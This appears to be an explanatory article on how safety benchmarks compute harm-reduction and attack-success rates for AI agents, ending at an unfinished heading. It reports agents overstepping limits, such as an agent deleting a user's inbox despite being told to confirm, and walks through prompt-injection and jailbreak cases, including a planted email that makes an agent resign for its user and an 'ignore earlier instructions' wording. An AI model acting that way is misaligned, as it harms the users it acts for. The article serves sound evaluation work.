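# How reported harm-reduction rates for AI agents are calculated, and how to read them

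## The counts behind a harm-reduction rate

A harm-reduction rate is how much less often an AI agent does something harmful with a safeguard than without one. Companies publish these rates in product launches and researchers publish them in papers, typically as claims like "cuts harmful actions by 80%". Each rate comes from a few counts: how many actions the agent attempted, how many of them were harmful, how many of the harmful ones the safeguard stopped, and how many harmless ones it also stopped. Different fractions made from the same counts give very different percentages, and all of them can be correct.

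### Agents, actions and runs

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes the task or needs something from the user.

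For example, a user might ask an email assistant to answer any unread messages that need a reply. The model issues a command to list the inbox, and the email program returns a list. The model then issues a command to open the top message, reads the text, and picks its next step. Each command is a tool call, and each tool call is one action, including sending a reply or deleting a thread. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle and calls whatever a tool returns an "observation". The observation is added to the agent's context, which is the text the model works from in the next round. So if a stranger wrote the message, the stranger's words are then in the same context as the user's request.

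A run is one complete attempt at a task. It usually contains many actions, so a rate can differ greatly depending on whether the evaluator counts runs or actions. The participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them. The agent therefore overstepped in 39% of actions and 100% of runs (own calculation). A scenario is the designed situation behind a run, such as a particular inbox, its messages and the user's request. Evaluators may run one scenario many times because a model may act differently each time.

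A safeguard is anything added to an agent to prevent harmful actions. One kind is a classifier, a second program or AI model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. Some safeguards make no such decision. Wang and colleagues tested their own safeguard against others, including one that repeats the user's request after every tool call and one that removes tools the task should not need. With these two, there are no blocked actions to count, so an evaluator can only compare how the agent behaves with and without them.

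### Where the harm comes from

Suppose one of the unread messages tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten emails to an outside address. A vulnerable model might do it. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to divert an agent from the user's task by planting instructions in content it reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration on the company's own browser agent. An automated attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send the CEO a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request, treated it as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf.

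The usual measure here is the attack success rate, the share of counted attack cases in which a person, a program or another AI model judges that the attacker's goal was met.

Harm can also start with the user, who might ask the assistant to write and send phishing emails. The agent would cause harm by doing what its user wants, so the tester checks whether it refuses or the safeguard steps in. Agents often refuse such requests even without the safeguard. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gathered agent records from several test sets, including AgentHarm, whose harmful requests are often direct, and found that agents typically refused those requests outright. In a test like that, a safeguard has little harm left to prevent.

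In an unprompted overstep, the agent goes past what the user allowed, though nobody asked for harm and no attacker is involved. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and that her real inbox was too large for the check-with-me instructions used in the pilot.

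In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and ran them on four models in a range of set-ups. Agents went outside their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). The researchers chose both the pressures and the attacks, so these rates don't show which problem is more common in daily use. But they do suggest that a safeguard tested only on planted instructions may not address the main danger.

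Developers test these sources separately. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 has separate headings for malicious use, prompt injection and "overly agentic" actions. A single safeguard can cover fewer sources. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent, and gives four reasons why an agent might act dangerously: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model pursuing its own goals. The list leaves out malicious users, which makes sense because the classifier stands in for the user's own approval. As a result, one company's figure for "harmful actions" may exclude a whole class of harm that another company's figure includes.

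### Four cells and three rates

In this invented example, an evaluator lets the email assistant work through 100 runs with no safeguard and records the 1,000 actions it takes. A judge labels 50 of them harmful and 950 harmless. We assume for now that the judge is always right, although real judges are not. The evaluator then tests a safeguard on the same 1,000 actions and notes which ones it would have blocked.

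| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Every action falls into exactly one of the four inner cells. In statistical terms, the cells contain 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 19 false positives and 931 true negatives, where "positive" means that the safeguard raised the alarm.

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the safeguard lets through. Its denominator is the harmful row:

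miss rate = harmful and allowed ÷ (harmful and blocked + harmful and allowed) = 10 ÷ (40 + 10) = 20%

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. Its denominator is the harmless row:

false-positive rate = harmless and blocked ÷ (harmless and blocked + harmless and allowed) = 19 ÷ (19 + 931) = 2%

Precision is the share of blocked actions that were in fact harmful. For this one the evaluator reads down the "Blocked" column:

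precision = harmful and blocked ÷ (harmful and blocked + harmless and blocked) = 40 ÷ (40 + 19) = 68%

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both use the 19 wrongly blocked actions. The safeguard blocks only one harmless action in fifty, but about a third of the actions it blocks are harmless, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. Precision therefore changes with the base rate, the share of actions in a given setting that are harmful, even if the safeguard works just as well.

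Many papers report the share of harmful actions caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate. That share is 80% here, and it is called recall, true-positive rate or detection rate. Luo and colleagues treat recall as more important than precision because, they argue, a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. They also acknowledge that the whole scheme has a weakness, because a yes-or-no label gives every harm the same weight. In the table, a leaked tax return and a wrongly deleted newsletter each count as one.

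Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is the figure to be most wary of. The safeguard scores (40 + 931) ÷ 1,000, or 97.1%, but one that allowed everything would still score 95%.

### From two rates to a reduction

The miss rate describes the safeguard. A reduction describes what happens to the agent's behaviour, and it needs a comparison. The baseline rate is the harmful-action rate measured without the safeguard, here 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. If the blocked actions simply never happen, 10 harmful ones remain out of the original 1,000, which is 1%. Then:

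absolute reduction = baseline rate − rate with the safeguard = 5% − 1% = 4 percentage points

relative reduction = absolute reduction ÷ baseline rate = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Both numbers refer to the same 40 actions. The term "percentage points" matters because "reduces harm by 4%" could mean a fall from 5% to 1% or from 5% to 4.8%.

Medicine has debated these two measures for decades. In a diabetes drug trial cited in *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026), 4.8% of patients on placebo had a major cardiovascular event, against 3.8% of those on the drug. The relative reduction was about a fifth and the absolute reduction was one percentage point, or one event prevented for every 100 patients treated over roughly 16 months. The email safeguard, by comparison, prevents one harmful action for every 25 actions it reviews. According to *A methodological survey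 of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, a 2013 study protocol, clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, although the effect is the same. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 addition to medicine's CONSORT reporting guidelines, recommends giving both measures because a relative figure alone can exaggerate the effect when the outcome is rare.

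In the example, the relative reduction equals the share of harmful actions caught because both calculations use the same fixed list of actions. The 1,000 cancels out, leaving 1 − 10 ÷ 50. With a live agent, the two figures can differ. Anthropic's classifier returns each refusal to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the job. The new attempt may be harmless, or it may be a harmful action that wasn't on the fixed list. AgentArmor, the safeguard that Wang and colleagues built, instead rejects the whole run, including any harmless work the agent had yet to do. An 80% detection rate on recorded actions is therefore a prediction of the live reduction, probably a decent one in many cases, but checking it still requires running the agent.

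### One safeguard, many percentages

More headline rates can be reported for the invented example if its harmful actions are split by cause and by run. Of the 50 harmful actions, 30 followed planted instructions, and the safeguard caught 28 of those. Another 15 were unprompted oversteps, of which it caught 9, and the other 5 were things the user asked for, of which it caught 3. All 50 occurred in 20 of the 100 runs, and the 10 that the safeguard missed occurred in 8 runs.

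| Claim about the safeguard | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions that were harmless | 931 ÷ 941 | 98.9% |
| Correct decisions | 971 ÷ 1,000 | 97.1% |
| Actions from planted instructions blocked | 28 ÷ 30 | 93% |
| Relative reduction in harmful actions | (50 − 10) ÷ 50 | 80% |
| Blocked actions that were harmful | 40 ÷ 59 | 68% |
| Relative reduction in runs with any harmful action | (20 − 8) ÷ 20 | 60% |
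| Unprompted oversteps blocked | 9 ÷ 15 | 60% |
| Absolute reduction in harmful actions | 5% − 1% | 4 points |

A marketing department could pick 98.9% and a critic could pick 60%, and neither would be lying. What ends up in print depends on these choices:

- whether one case is an action, a run or a scenario, and which cases the evaluator leaves out
- which sources of harm the test contains, and in what mix
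- how hard the attacks are
- who labels the actions, and what they count as harmful
- which baseline the evaluator uses, and whether the reduction is absolute or relative
- whether the figure describes the test set or an estimate for real use
- whether blocked harmless actions and lost task success appear next to it

Wang and colleagues' headline result is that AgentArmor reduces the attack success rate to 3% and lowers task success, the share of legitimate user tasks completed, by about one percentage point. In their comparison with simpler defences, the undefended rate was 41%, so the absolute reduction is 38 percentage points and the relative reduction is 93% (own calculations, as are the other reductions here). Averaged over nine types of attack on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate falls from 28% to 4%, an absolute reduction of 24 points and a relative reduction of 86%. With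 the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it falls from 17% to 3%, a reduction of 14 points, or 82%. Some of the nine types are weak attacks. Plain "direct" commands, for example, succeeded only 4% of the time with no defence, and AgentArmor detected only 40% of those that succeeded.

The 4% is hard to reconcile with the paper's table. The nine rates with AgentArmor on range from 0% to 4% and average about 2%, which would make the relative reduction 93% again. That also fits better with the paper's 93% detection rate for the same tests. Task success also has two values, 72% without an attack and 48% with one, and the one-point drop in the headline refers only to task success without an attack.

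## Deciding what counts as one case and which runs to leave out

Before calculating a rate, an evaluator has to decide what to count. One case might be an action, a run, a scenario or an attacker's goal. The attacker might get one try or hundreds, and an attack might count as successful when it first diverts the agent or only once it has done its damage. The evaluator also has to decide whether to keep runs that go wrong for reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers make these choices differently, and many papers don't state them.

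### Actions, runs, scenarios and goals

In the invented email example, the agent took 1,000 actions in 100 runs. Suppose those runs covered 25 scenarios, four times each, and the planted instructions were aimed at five goals, such as forwarding or deleting mail. Without the safeguard, the 20 runs with a harmful action came from 8 scenarios, and the agent carried out 4 of the 5 goals at least once. With the safeguard, the agent still took harmful actions in 6 scenarios and carried out 2 of the goals.

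| Unit | Question it answers | No safeguard | With safeguard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | How much of what the agent does is harmful? | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Run | How often does a task involve any harm? | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 60% |
| Scenario | In how many situations can harm happen? | 8 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 25% |
| Attacker's goal | How many of the attacker's aims are achievable? | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

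The larger units show smaller reductions here because a single missed action is enough to make a whole run or scenario count as harmful.

Counting actions suits someone tuning a classifier, since the classifier evaluates one action at a time. But the rate then depends on how many steps the agent takes. If the agent needed twice as many harmless actions to do the same work, the baseline rate would fall from 5% to 2.6% even though the agent did the same harm.

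Users probably care more about runs than about individual actions, and a safeguard can block many actions without making runs any safer. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary tasks but tampered with the agents' "skills", which are packaged instructions and helper files for a particular kind of work. In one experiment, they added guardrails to Claude Code to block dangerous tool calls. The guardrails blocked eight calls, in six of the 60 cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of those six, and the total number of successful attacks rose from 19 to 20. Counting blocked calls would make these guardrails look useful even though they didn't reduce the number of runs in which the attack succeeded.

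Counting scenarios gives a better idea of how much evidence a test contains. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. It found that whether an attack succeeded depended more on the user's request than on the attacker's instruction. With only 17 requests, the 1,054 cases therefore hold much less information than 1,054 unrelated situations would. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,960 trials in each of its two main settings, from 14 models and a benchmark of 35 tasks, with five runs per task. Those trials work out at 28 tasks per model rather than 35 (own calculation), a mismatch that readers can spot only when a paper gives its counts.

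Repeating each scenario is still worthwhile because results can change between runs. Jin and colleagues put one agent through the same 60 cases three times and got 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks. In one group of ten cases, the count was 2 in the first run and 6 in the next two. A safeguard that appears to prevent three or four attacks out of 60 may therefore have done nothing. They also tried written safety instructions, which brought the count down from 25 to 18. That is a bigger change than the reruns produced, though it comes from a single run of each case.

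The attacker's goal is the easiest unit to overlook because of the name "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, but researchers usually compute a share of goals. Their examples come from jailbreaking, where an attacker rewords a request or changes a model's settings until the model answers something it would normally refuse. The goal might be to get instructions for building a phishing website. The attacker can try hundreds of prompts, and in many papers the goal counts as met if any of them works.

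### How many tries the attacker gets

If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

probability that at least one of k tries succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This grows quickly. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak succeeded at a rate of 0.89 on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, against 0.31 for a well-known rival method. Their method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. The rival method refined a string of text to add to the request over 500 steps, but then got only one response. The 0.89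 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single response is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the rival method's 500 intermediate strings.

They also reran the experiment with 49 responses under each setting. The single-try rate stayed at about 0.2 under almost every setting, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's output more random. So most of the advantage that Huang and colleagues found came from asking many times.

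In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and put each one, without a jailbreak, 50 times to a Llama 2 model set to give very random output. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and many of the others were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but many elaborate jailbreaks seem to have done worse than repeating the plain request.

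The researchers liken comparing 0.89 with 0.31 to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would not fix such a trial. It fails a condition they call conceptual coherence, which is that two rates are worth comparing only if they measure comparable quantities. For a safeguard, this requires at least that the attacker get the same number of tries before and after the safeguard is added. A company makes the same mistake if it compares its own single-try rate with a competitor's best-of-100 rate. The researchers' other condition is that each rate measures its quantity accurately, which depends partly on the judge.

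Even with equal tries, the reduction depends on how many there are. Take a safeguard that lowers the chance of success per try from 10% to 2% in every scenario (own calculations):

| Tries | At least one success, no safeguard | At least one success, with safeguard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2% |

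The 80% is the right figure if each user meets a given attack once. An attacker who can send the same person 200 emails needs only one to work, and the safeguard does very little against that attacker. But a large number of tries, k, pushes nearly every attack success rate towards 100%, which hides real improvements. Retries can also be risky for the attacker, since the user may notice the strange emails or the provider may close the attacker's account. The number of tries should therefore match how many a real attacker could make before being stopped, which evaluators rarely know.

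It would help if papers gave the single-try rate for each scenario, not just the average, so that readers could work out the result for any k. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 20%. If it always works in 20 scenarios out of 100 and never in the rest, 50 tries still give 20%. If it works a fifth of the time in every scenario, 50 tries give practically 100%. This is also why the best-of-49 rate in the rerun could rise while the single-try rate stayed flat. More random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for many others from almost zero to slightly above it, so more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

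The formula also applies to accidents. An agent that has a 1% chance of deleting something important in each run has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs.

Some evaluators approach repetition from the defender's side, with a measure called pass^k. It is the probability that the agent passes all k runs of a task. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of ability, requires only one success.) In DUMA-Bench, a run passes if the agent meets every security requirement of the task. For a task with n runs, of which c passed, Aleksandrov and colleagues estimate it as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed:

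pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If four runs out of five passed, pass^1 is 4 ÷ 5 (80%), pass^2 is 6 ÷ 10 (60%), and pass^5 is zero. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

In tasks where someone impersonates a customer, the score fell from 0.946 for one run to 0.870 for five. In tasks about managing computing infrastructure, it fell from 0.584 for one run to 0.420 for four. For a single task, pass^k equals one minus the attacker's best-of-k rate, so agents in the customer-impersonation tasks failed 5% of the time in one run and at least once in five runs 13% of the time. If every task had carried the same risk, the five-run failure rate would have been 24% (own calculations). The failures must therefore be concentrated in a few tasks, which a safeguard's developer would want to know.

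### How far the attack has to get

An attack on an agent usually takes several steps. The agent reads the planted text, starts to follow it, and eventually sends money or a file, for example. The measured success rate can depend heavily on which step the evaluator checks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In WASP, a benchmark in which a browsing agent meets planted instructions on web pages, attacks have an intermediate success rate of up to 85.7% and an end-to-end rate of 16.7%. AgentPoison, an attack that plants malicious records where an agent looks things up, succeeds 81.2% of the time if the agent only has to retrieve a planted record, and 62.6% if the attack has to run to the end.

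Papers define WASP's "intermediate" rate differently. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes it as covering an agent that the attack diverts at any point. *AgentWatcher* (2026) checks only the step where the model sees the planted instruction, because in WASP the instruction appears only on the first page. An agent that ignored the instruction at first but followed it later would count only under *Meta-SecAlign*'s definition.

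The end-to-end rate has the advantage of counting harm that happened. But an agent that tries to follow the attacker and fails through clumsiness, for example by getting lost on the website, counts as safe, even though a more capable model might finish the job. Safeguards can also affect the two rates differently. A filter on outgoing email acts at the very end, so it could cut the end-to-end rate to almost nothing without changing the intermediate rate.

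InjecAgent reports separate results for the two steps in its data-theft cases, where the agent has to fetch the user's private data and then send it to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and nearly always went on to send it. Anthropic's Claude-2 fetched it in 26.5% of cases but sent it in only 58% of those. The gap between the two models is six percentage points for fetching the data and 17 points for completing both steps (own calculations).

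Counting partial successes can change how agents rank. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate Android phones, and its attack success rate includes attacks that the agent carried out only in part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on this measure than GUI-Owl, a specialised phone agent, with an attack success rate of 47.5% against 44.3%. If only complete attacks count, Claude did better, at 33% against 37% (own calculations).

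A low end-to-end rate makes a safeguard hard to test because there is little harm to prevent. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a browser safeguard, reran WASP and found an end-to-end rate below 17% for OpenAI's o1 and below 7% for the other models. With WASP's 84 cases, 7% is fewer than six successful attacks. *ceLLMate* judged these attacks too weak to be a useful test, and instead used scripts to carry out the attacker's 12 goals directly on the software site GitLab, as if the agent were already fully under the attacker's control. The safeguard blocked all 12. This is good evidence about the last step of an attack, but it doesn't show how often an agent would reach that step.

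### Runs that never met the attack

Phone agents often fail before anything dangerous happens because they tap the wrong button or can't find the message containing the planted text. Chen and colleagues give every run one of five labels: the agent carried out the attack, carried out part of it, resisted it and finished the user's task, resisted it without finishing the task, or never reached the planted text. They exclude runs with the last label from the denominator.

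The calculation leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the planted text, because an agent that never saw the attack hasn't resisted it. MAI-UI-8B, the weakest of the six agents, failed to reach the text in 53 of 142 tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro failed in only 12. In the remaining runs, the attack success rate was 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B and 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Over all 142 tasks, the rates would be 25% and 61% (own calculations), which would make MAI-UI-8B look even safer because it reached the planted text less often.

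That is a good argument when the question is how well a model resists an attack. It becomes much shakier when the evaluator compares an agent with and without a safeguard, because the safeguard itself may change which runs reach the attack. Here is an invented case:

| | No safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Never reached the attack | 30 | 60 |
| Reached the attack | 70 | 40 |
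| Ended in harm | 7 | 4 |
| Harm rate over all runs | 7% | 4% |
| Harm rate among runs that reached the attack | 10% | 10% |

Over all runs, the safeguard reduces the harm rate by 43% (3 ÷ 7). Among runs that reached the attack, it does not reduce it at all. We would expect these numbers if something stopped 30 of the 70 exposed runs at random, since the remaining 40 would produce about 7 × 40 ÷ 70 = 4 harmful runs.

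The right figure depends on why those runs stopped. If the safeguard kept the agent away from untrustworthy pages, the protection is real, and dropping the runs would hide its entire effect. If the safeguard confused the agent into giving up early, harm fell only because the agent did less work. If the test server was down, the 43% is an accident and zero is the better estimate. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the percentages alone. They also need the number of dropped runs on each side and some account of why they failed.

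The remaining runs may also differ in kind. If a safeguard keeps agents away from crude attacks but not subtle ones, the harm rate among exposed runs could rise even though fewer users are harmed.

The choice sometimes makes little difference. Chen and colleagues added a warning to the agents' instructions, telling them not to trust content they came across. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the number of dropped runs went from 18 to 15 and the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0%, a relative reduction of 28%. Over all 142 tasks, the reduction is 27%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the reduction is 28% without the dropped runs and 30% over all tasks (own calculations). About the same number of runs dropped out with and without the warning, so leaving them out has little effect on the comparison. With the warning, however, far more agents resisted the attack but then failed to finish the user's task.

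An evaluator can also avoid the problem by starting every case after the agent has seen the planted text. InjecAgent assumes that the agent has already made the right tool call and received the text, and tests only what the agent does next. Every case then tests whether the agent resists the text, but the results don't reflect the benefit of safeguards that work by keeping the agent away from it.

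### Timeouts, garbled outputs and unfinished tasks

Runs can also break down after the agent has met the attack. *Heads of Security* (2026) limits how much text an agent may process in one run. If the agent exceeds the limit, the run stops, and both the user's task and the attacker's task count as failed. The limit is the same for every defence, and no harm occurred before the cut-off, but a defence that makes the agent process more text will cause more runs to be cut off and so appear safer. Those runs should also lower the task success rate, but a reader will see this only by looking at both numbers.

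InjecAgent has the opposite rule for broken outputs. Zhan and colleagues exclude responses that ignore the required format, pointlessly repeat the previous tool call or contain nothing of substance, on the grounds that these are neither successful nor failed attacks. To their credit, they publish rates both ways:

| Model | Successful attacks among valid outputs | Successful attacks among all outputs |
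|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 86.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4 | 23.6% | 23.3% |

More than half of Llama2-70B's outputs were invalid, so excluding them more than doubles its rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are equally vulnerable when only valid outputs count, but GPT-3.5 looks five points safer when all outputs do. The rate among valid outputs is better for judging a model's resistance, since nobody would want to rely on garbled text as a defence. The rate over all outputs is closer to what a user of that system would experience. When evaluating a safeguard, it's important to check whether it lowered the share of valid outputs. If it did, part of the reduction over all outputs may come from breaking the agent.

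Alongside their main rate, Jin and colleagues report a stricter one that covers only runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task. This excludes agents that stayed safe by achieving nothing. Attacks that succeed in the remaining runs are particularly nasty because the user gets a finished job and has no reason to suspect anything.

Counting only completed tasks can raise or lower the attack success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, the rate was 15.5% over all cases and 24.2% over completed tasks. For GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, it was 41.8% over all cases and 34.8% over completed tasks. GPT-5.5 therefore looks 2.7 times as vulnerable as Opus over all cases, but 1.4 times as vulnerable over completed tasks (own calculations).

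I would not use the stricter rate as the headline figure, and Jin and colleagues don't either. It excludes attacks that ruin the user's task, which users would surely want counted. For Opus, this removes 9 of the 24 successful attacks (own calculation). The remaining groups can also be very small. In one of the paper's breakdowns, a rate of 100% is based on three runs.

In another kind of stopped run from SkillSafetyBench, the model provider's own security check halted GPT-5.5's work in one case before the agent had produced anything. The benchmark correctly recorded that no attack had occurred, and the provider's check is arguably part of the system. But the check prevented the harm, so an evaluator would be wrong to credit another safeguard.

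### What papers report

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 papers about threats to agents and recorded which measures they used. In 66 of them, the headline result was an attack success rate or an equivalent. Only 19 of those 66 also reported how much useful work the agent did under the same attack, and only 14 papers reported how much time or how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the attack took.

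Papers use the same name for many different measures. One paper counts an attack as successful when a malicious record enters the agent's memory, whether or not the agent ever acts on it. Another counts a success if any of several reworded prompts works. Two papers both report an average of 84.30%, but for different events in different sets of agents. According to the survey, denominators often differ or are missing. The papers it covers are mostly about attacks, so its count doesn't show how well papers about safeguards do, but safeguard papers often take their benchmarks and definitions from the attack literature.

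The survey has three recommendations:

- state the denominator and the condition for success with every rate, and give the end-to-end rate alongside any earlier-stage rate
- report useful work done under the same attack
- report what the attack and the defence cost in tokens and time

A report on a safeguard test should include the number of tries and the number of excluded runs, given separately for runs with and without the safeguard. A record of every run is also useful. Chouldechova and colleagues had hoped to reanalyse other researchers' logs but found they weren't detailed enough, so they had to run the experiments again.

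## Assembling the harmful test cases

After deciding what counts as one case, evaluators write cases by hand, generate them with a model, pair user tasks with attacker goals from separate lists, or adapt real incidents. Each method overrepresents some kinds of cases. Because a reported reduction is an average over all the cases, the most common kinds affect it most.

### Four sources of cases

Hand-written cases tend to be clear and easy to grade, but they are limited to what their writers thought of. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, collected harmful requests that a user might make to an agent. They tried generating these with language models but found the results poor and unrealistic, so they wrote each request themselves and had another person review it. The requests are explicitly malicious, which leaves out the ambiguous ones where a safeguard is most likely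 to go wrong. Each of the 11 categories has exactly ten requests, so copyright infringement counts as much as terrorism, regardless of how often each comes up in real use.

Models can generate thousands of test cases cheaply, but they tend to repeat themselves, especially when training rewards them for every attack that works. Reusing an attack that has already worked is the easiest way to earn more reward.

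Test cases can be built by crossing, which means pairing every user task with every attacker goal. *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of prompt injection cases, has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that these produce 560 cases, because they are crossed only within each of three environments. Crossing gives extra weight to environments with many tasks and goals, and it creates pairs that no real attacker would choose.

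Test cases adapted from incidents are based on failures that actually happened. But they tend to overrepresent dramatic and irreversible failures, because people publish post-mortems about deleted databases and rarely about minor errors such as archiving the wrong newsletter.

Crossing and rewording are probably popular partly because they take less work than building each case from scratch. In *ClashBench* (2026), each of the 268 cases has its own software environment. Adding a case means setting up and debugging its environment, writing a grader and validating the result.

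Existing benchmarks also concentrate on certain attacks and test settings. Shahriar and colleagues found many benchmarks for attacks that arrive through the user's request or a tool's output, but few for attacks through messages between agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, of which 34 run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and 26 give the agent a restricted set of tools. Different benchmarks also ranked models in contradictory orders, which is a good reason to test a safeguard on more than one.

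### Three sets from 2024

In one AgentHarm request, the agent has to find someone on the dark web who forges passports and email them an order. Each of the 110 base requests appears in four versions: a detailed one, an open-ended one with some details removed, and a copy of each with a hint about which tool to use first. That makes 440 tasks. The researchers keep 132 private and set 44 aside for tuning, leaving 264 in the public test set, equivalent to 66 base requests (own calculation). The tools are imitations. The dark-web search, for example, returns made-up addresses if the query contains the word "passport". Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tasks easier and less realistic, and describe the tasks as proxies for harm.

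Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a set for prompt injection. They designed 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for four simulated environments, and crossed them within each environment. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the case counts for a later version, 1.2.1:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
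| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Only Workspace grew. With 40 user tasks, its 560 cases work out to 14 attacker goals instead of 6. The eight new goals added 320 cases and raised Workspace's share of the set from 38% to 59% (own calculations). This shift alone can change the overall attack success rate. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time in Workspace and 40% elsewhere, the same agent would have an overall rate of 29% on the old version and 22% on the new one. Anyone comparing AgentDojo rates from two papers therefore needs to know which version each used.

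The choice of attacker goals also affects the baseline rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code, so adding more goals of that kind would lower the rate. In their main comparison of models, all 629 cases used the same attack template, a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's.

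*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with ten scenarios including finance and online shopping. It has ten agents, 50 user tasks, 400 attack tasks and 400 attack tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attack tool. One of these tools is named "DataWiping", so a safeguard might detect the danger from the name alone, which it couldn't do if an attacker misused an ordinary email tool.

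Agent Security Bench has five wordings for its injections. The plainest is an order to follow the attacker's instruction using only the attack tool. The other four precede that order with special characters such as a line break, a command to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that the task is complete, or all three. In the paper's tests of undefended agents, the success rates for a single wording are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 cases. The averages over five wordings are multiples of 0.05%, which suggests 2,000 cases (own inference), but these would be the same 400 attack tasks, each in five wordings.

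Researchers still use all three sets. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) includes AgentHarm results for 19 models and AgentDojo results for five. *AgentDyn* lists AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench among the three most common benchmarks for agent security, but criticises them as too simple because tasks in Agent Security Bench take one step and those in AgentDojo take three on average.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard on all three benchmarks and reported that it reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. They had trained its classifier partly on recorded runs from three Agent Security Bench scenarios. On recorded runs from the other seven, it made correct decisions 29 percentage points more often than the best competitor. Its lead was 12 points on AgentDojo and 3 points on AgentHarm, neither of which was in the training data (own calculations). The lead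 on Agent Security Bench may be larger because the competitors are bad at that benchmark, or because the test scenarios closely resemble the training scenarios.

### More cases without more evidence

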